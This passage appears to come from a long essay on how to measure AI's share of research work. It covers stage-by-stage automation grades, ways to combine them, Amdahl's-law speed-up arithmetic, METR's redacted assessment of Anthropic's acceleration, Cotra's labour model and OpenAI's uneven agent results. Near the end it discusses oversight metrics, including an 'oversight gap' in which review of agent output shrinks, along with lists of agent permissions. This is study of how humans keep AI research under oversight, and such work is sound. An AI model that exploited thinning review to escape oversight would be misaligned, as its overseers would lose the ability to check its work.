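| A or B at one stage or more, by subtraction | 43.3% | 44.7% |

The bottom row is the most useful for judging whether one level can represent a whole paper. Even at a conference that required AI to be the main contributor, more than four in ten submissions had at least one stage where people reportedly did half the work or more. The share of D answers also rose from under a third for hypotheses to almost half for data analysis and more than half for writing, according to an expert comment published by Scimex. A single level would hide this pattern, which the builders of ZGCM-1 also reported when they rated design below execution.

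Bianchi and colleagues think the lower share of papers with a D at every stage among those accepted suggests that better work involved more people. The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. About seven accepted papers had a D at every stage, while the overall rate would predict about 11, and chance could explain the gap. The share with a C or D at every stage was almost the same among accepted papers as overall.

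The answers are also self-reports, and authors who wanted to qualify had a reason to overstate the AI's share. It is unclear what 95% of a hypothesis would be. If authors measured the AI's share by the amount of text, the mathematician who sent 40 messages would have to give her agent a D for the stage in which she supplied the method.

The four stages also leave out some human steps. A researcher could have AI produce 20 papers, submit the best one and truthfully report four Ds, because the checklist has no stage for selection. It also doesn't record whether anyone checked the work, so a paper could have a D for writing whether a co-author had read it closely or nobody had read it. When the organisers searched for every reference automatically, only about 44% of submissions had none that looked invented. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a more detailed checklist of this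 kind, and adding questions about selection and checking would help.

### The defence of a single level

Supporters of a single ladder can reply that a summary is supposed to leave things out. For many results, a single level would leave out very little. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. In such cases people set a problem and later decided what to publish, and one level describes nearly all the work between those two steps.

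For more complicated projects, the most consequential human step could define the level. The driving levels already work somewhat like this, since a feature stays at Level 3 if even one kind of emergency needs a person. A research scale could have a low level for results where a person supplied the key idea, a middle level where a person only chose among approaches the system found, and a high level where a person only set the problem. The level would then depend on the one message that changed the method, not on the 39 that told the agent to keep going.

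This rule gives sensible answers for the two proofs. It would put the Riemann proof at the low level and the Navier–Stokes proof, on OpenAI's account, at the middle one. That agrees with Quanta Magazine's impression that the Riemann proof depended more on its human guide than other recent results did. The rule is also easier to explain than averaging six grades, another way to turn a profile into a single figure.

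It is harder to apply to research than to driving, though, because a car's designers decide in advance what the person must be ready to do. Nobody planned for a person to find the right setting in Alpöge's project and for Claude to then overtake. Graders have to work out afterwards which step mattered most, which means guessing what would have happened without it. Marcus may be right that Claude would have failed alone, and Claude did fail in the earlier attempt that produced the by-product. In September, OpenAI also set agents on open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but within days it was moving agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. Both attempts came before the October result that opens Alpöge's timeline, so neither shows what Claude could have done alone by November.

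Some of these guesses are testable. OpenAI could give the same model the Navier–Stokes problem without the Euler solution or the shared insights, and see whether it still finds a proof. It would have to keep the published proof out of the agents' copy of the internet. The test could also be expensive, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the original effort cost "millions of dollars". Publishing the prompts would be far cheaper, and would let other mathematicians judge whether any contained an essential idea. OpenAI says it offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Alpöge's messages to Claude would help answer the same question about the Riemann proof.

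Graders could write the decisive step beside the level, as in "C, because a person chose which ideas to combine". For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI might write that people chose the problem and directed the agents, while Buckmaster might mark the source of the method as uncertain. Readers would then know what the two sides disagree about.

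## Whether stage grades can be combined into one figure

A level based on the most consequential human step reflects only one part of a stage profile. A figure that reflects the whole profile has to combine the grades, and the result depends largely on the rule used to combine them.

The table shows an invented project, graded from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale. The last three columns measure the size of each stage in different ways.

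| Stage | Grade | Tasks | Hours people now spend | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 2 | 5 | 30 | 2% |
| Designing experiments | 4 | 15 | 8 | 3% |
| Running experiments | 4 | 20 | 5 | 85% |
| Analysing the data | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5% |
| Writing up | 3 | 8 | 15 | 2% |
| Choosing what to do next | 1 | 2 | 35 | 3% |

### Lowest, highest and mean

The lowest grade is 1, the highest is 4 and the mean is 3. The project's owners could report any of these without changing the grades.

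Taking the lowest stage grade as the overall grade assumes that a high grade at one stage can't make up for a low grade at another. This is right if the question is whether the project can run unattended, and Hung and colleagues use this rule for materials laboratories. But the rule hides progress, because the project could improve to 5 at every stage except the last and still get a 1.

Taking the highest stage grade assumes readers want to know the most a system can do. Ding and colleagues follow this rule in their survey of AI scientist systems, and it suits a catalogue of what developers have built. The rule is too generous for grading a whole project, because one highly automated stage is enough to earn a 4.

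The mean treats the gaps between grades as equal. Suppose a second project gets a 3 at every stage, so its mean is also 3. To compare the two, a rater might estimate what share of the work AI does at each grade. If grades 1 to 4 stand for 2%, 15%, 50% and 90%, AI does about 56% of the first project and 50% of the second. If they stand for 5%, 30%, 70% and 80%, the figures are about 58% and 70%, and the order reverses. Both conversions fit the rubric, which describes AI's share only as "large parts" of a task at grade 3 and "most" of it at grade 4.

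Anthropic's index avoids the problem by reporting the share of work at or above a given grade, which requires only that the grades be in the right order. By this measure, AI leads half of the stages in the first project, but the share would still be half if the grades of the other three stages dropped to 0.

A plain mean also gives every stage equal weight, even though the stages differ in size. Weighting the grades by number of tasks gives 3.6, by cost 3.9 and by hours 2.2. The cost figure is high because the experiments use expensive equipment, and the hours figure is low because people spend most of their time on the stages where AI does least.

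Weighting stages by the hours people currently spend on them can lower the combined figure when AI does more of the work. If AI takes over running experiments completely, that stage rises to grade 5, but the five hours people spent on it drop to zero. The stage then has no weight, and the project's average falls from 2.2 to 2.1. Using the hours each stage took before AI arrived would prevent this, but people would have to remember or estimate them.

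### From grades to speed

Forecasters want a combined figure mainly to predict how fast research will go, and for that they need times. If the stages of a project follow one another, the calculation is the one that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ(pᵢ/sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the original time that stage i took, sᵢ is how many times faster that stage now goes, and Σ means adding up the results for all the stages.

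Suppose a project used to take ten days and AI makes 80% of the work go ten times faster. Eight days shrink to 0.8 and the other two are unchanged, so the project takes 2.8 days, about 3.6 times faster. If AI did the eight days' work instantly, the project would still take two days, five times faster than at the start. If AI instead stayed at ten times faster and the other two days were halved, the project would take 1.8 days, about 5.6 times faster than at the start.

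Grades don't measure either quantity in the formula. Suppose the three stages at grade 4 in the invented project now go ten times faster and the others have not changed. If those three stages used to take up 80% of the time, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster, but if they took up 40%, it goes only about 1.6 times faster. A stage can also get a high grade without going any faster. A robot that looks after a cell culture by itself could get a 5, but the cells would grow no faster.

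Anthropic's published shares don't determine the speed-up either. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research, collaborated on roughly another 64%, and had a smaller part in the rest. As a rough exercise, we can treat these as shares of the original time and assume that the work Claude leads goes ten times as fast and the last 10% is unchanged. Research as a whole then goes 1.6 times as fast if the collaborative work goes 1.3 times as fast, and 3.5 times as fast if the collaborative work goes four times as fast.

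The formula also adds up the stages as if they happened one at a time, so it is wrong for a team that writes its paper while the experiments run. It omits new tasks, such as reviewing what agents produce, and delays at handovers. An agent that finishes at two in the morning may wait until a person arrives to choose the next step. Two half-day waits would lengthen the 2.8-day project to 3.8 days and cut the speed-up to 2.6.

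It also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an Anthropic researcher's account of experiments that people used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, people try far more of these experiments. Such a project might take as long as before but produce more findings, and the formula would show no speed-up.

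### What METR measured at Anthropic

Another approach is to ignore the stages and measure what the research produces. The outside evaluator METR did this for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

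METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. News coverage sometimes left out that limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduces the finding with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

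The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

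An average grade depends on the distance between grades, and a rate of progress on the index likewise depends on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. If ten points near the top represent a bigger advance than ten points lower down, a steady rise in the score means that progress is accelerating.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

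METR based its judgment on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted evidence including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. As Mowshowitz laments, readers therefore can't see the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck stood in the way. METR also published no speed-ups for individual stages of model training, so outsiders can't put Anthropic's numbers into the bottleneck formula, although METR may have seen enough to try.

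Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These precautions make it easier to trust METR's good faith, but METR could still have misinterpreted the hidden evidence.

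### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even an accurate figure for the pace of progress would not show how much automation had contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same training method produced its gains later there.

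This explanation is plausible for late 2025, and METR's view of that period is compatible with it. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so readers can't settle this from the public evidence.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, take METR's estimates that progress has doubled in speed and that 80% of the doubling is due to AI, and convert them into an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Simply taking 80% of the 100% increase would give a factor of 1.8, but if the separate causes multiply each other's effects, AI's part is 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.7.

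Small differences like this can matter when a company sets a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic says it "may imminently" do so. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

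Cotra interprets the threshold as requiring only a doubling that is mostly due to AI. If AI had to account for a doubling by itself, a factor of 1.7 would fall short. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report. A threshold of 2 makes the gap of 0.03 look decisive, although the uncertainty in the estimates is many times larger.

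### Working back from progress to labour

Cotra also reasons that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, the company's researchers must be working well over twice as fast, because they are only one of the things that progress depends on.

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Suppose computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Efficiency then has to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to be twice as fast, if the two used to contribute equally. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

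Researchers improve efficiency by testing ideas, which takes labour and computing. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and computing matter equally, each is raised to the power of one half, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the pace then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

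The bottleneck formula gives a very different answer from Cotra's model. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on their own work and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes their own work ten times faster. Under the bottleneck formula, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast, and extra labour could never make it more than twice as fast. In Cotra's model, ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast, with no upper limit as labour increases.

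In the bottleneck formula, researchers can only wait while computers are busy, whereas in Cotra's model they can put the extra labour to use, for instance by designing better experiments or dropping weak ones. Real research presumably falls somewhere in between. A stage profile doesn't help to choose between the models, because neither grade nor share of tasks shows whether more work at one stage can make up for a shortage at another.

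Cotra finds some support in a poll of Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The closeness of that figure to ten is weak evidence because, according to Brinsa, the polls were informal and employees voted with emoji reactions in Slack. METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

It is also unclear what the voters had in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speed-up of four to mean that Anthropic would value AI exactly as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Someone who clicks an emoji after an afternoon of fast coding may mean much less.

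Lifland and colleagues use two measures to estimate when a company would prefer automated AI researchers working alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI. The resulting dates are fairly close. Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation grades gives late 2027, while extending the staff's self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Neither method allows for automation speeding up further progress.

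### Uneven results at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI said it expected progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. In November, it published *The jagged frontier*, which tracks how its researchers use agents and spend their time, along with code, experiments and its own capability index. "Jagged" means that the agents do well on some research tasks and badly on others.

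Agents' success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

Averaging the two success rates gives 52%, which isn't accurate for either kind of work. The average is also a poor guide to speed. If a person needs 10% of the original time to check each attempt, and has to do the whole task by hand when the agent fails, the training-run checks would go about 3.2 times as fast and the inference coding about 1.2 times. If both used to take the same amount of time, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7. This is less than the 2.2 average of the two speed-ups because the slower work now takes up most of the time.

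Measures of activity can grow much faster than productivity. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay. If use doubled every month, it would rise eightfold in three months, but nobody suggests that OpenAI's research has sped up that much. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this figure almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

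A record of researchers' time is more useful for finding bottlenecks. In the ten-day project that AI cut to 2.8 days, the two unchanged days grew from 20% of the total to 71%. A manager who saw people's time concentrating in one stage like this would know where to look for the next improvement without grading any stages.

### Measures that need no levels

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking automation at AI companies, one of which is researchers' time. None of the metrics requires anyone to assign a level. The table lists some of them and ways each could mislead.

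| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Which stages still occupy people | People may record their time carelessly |
| Trials comparing people with and without AI | How much faster a stage goes | Short test tasks may be easier than real ones |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | A growing company may hire anyway |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines | The price of chips may change |
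| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still set the direction | Companies may disagree about what counts as high-stakes |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents can do without asking | Agents may rarely use a permission |

Time records and trials would supply rough values for the two quantities in the bottleneck formula. Both measure hours, which people can safely add and average because 20 hours is twice as long as ten, whereas grade 4 is not twice grade 2. Collecting these measurements takes effort, however. Chan and colleagues regard headcount, capital share and the distribution of computing power as relatively straightforward for a company to track, and trials as much harder.

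Companies may keep a metric private even when it is easy to measure. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues anticipate such reluctance and suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

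Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Automation grades can fail to reflect this gap. If agents produce twice as much code next year while people spend the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets half as much review time, but the work may stay at grade 4.

Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and they want people to read several together. In one of their examples, a company uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. Together, the two trends would be a serious warning, but an index that counted the decisions as progress and the defects as a setback could remain unchanged.
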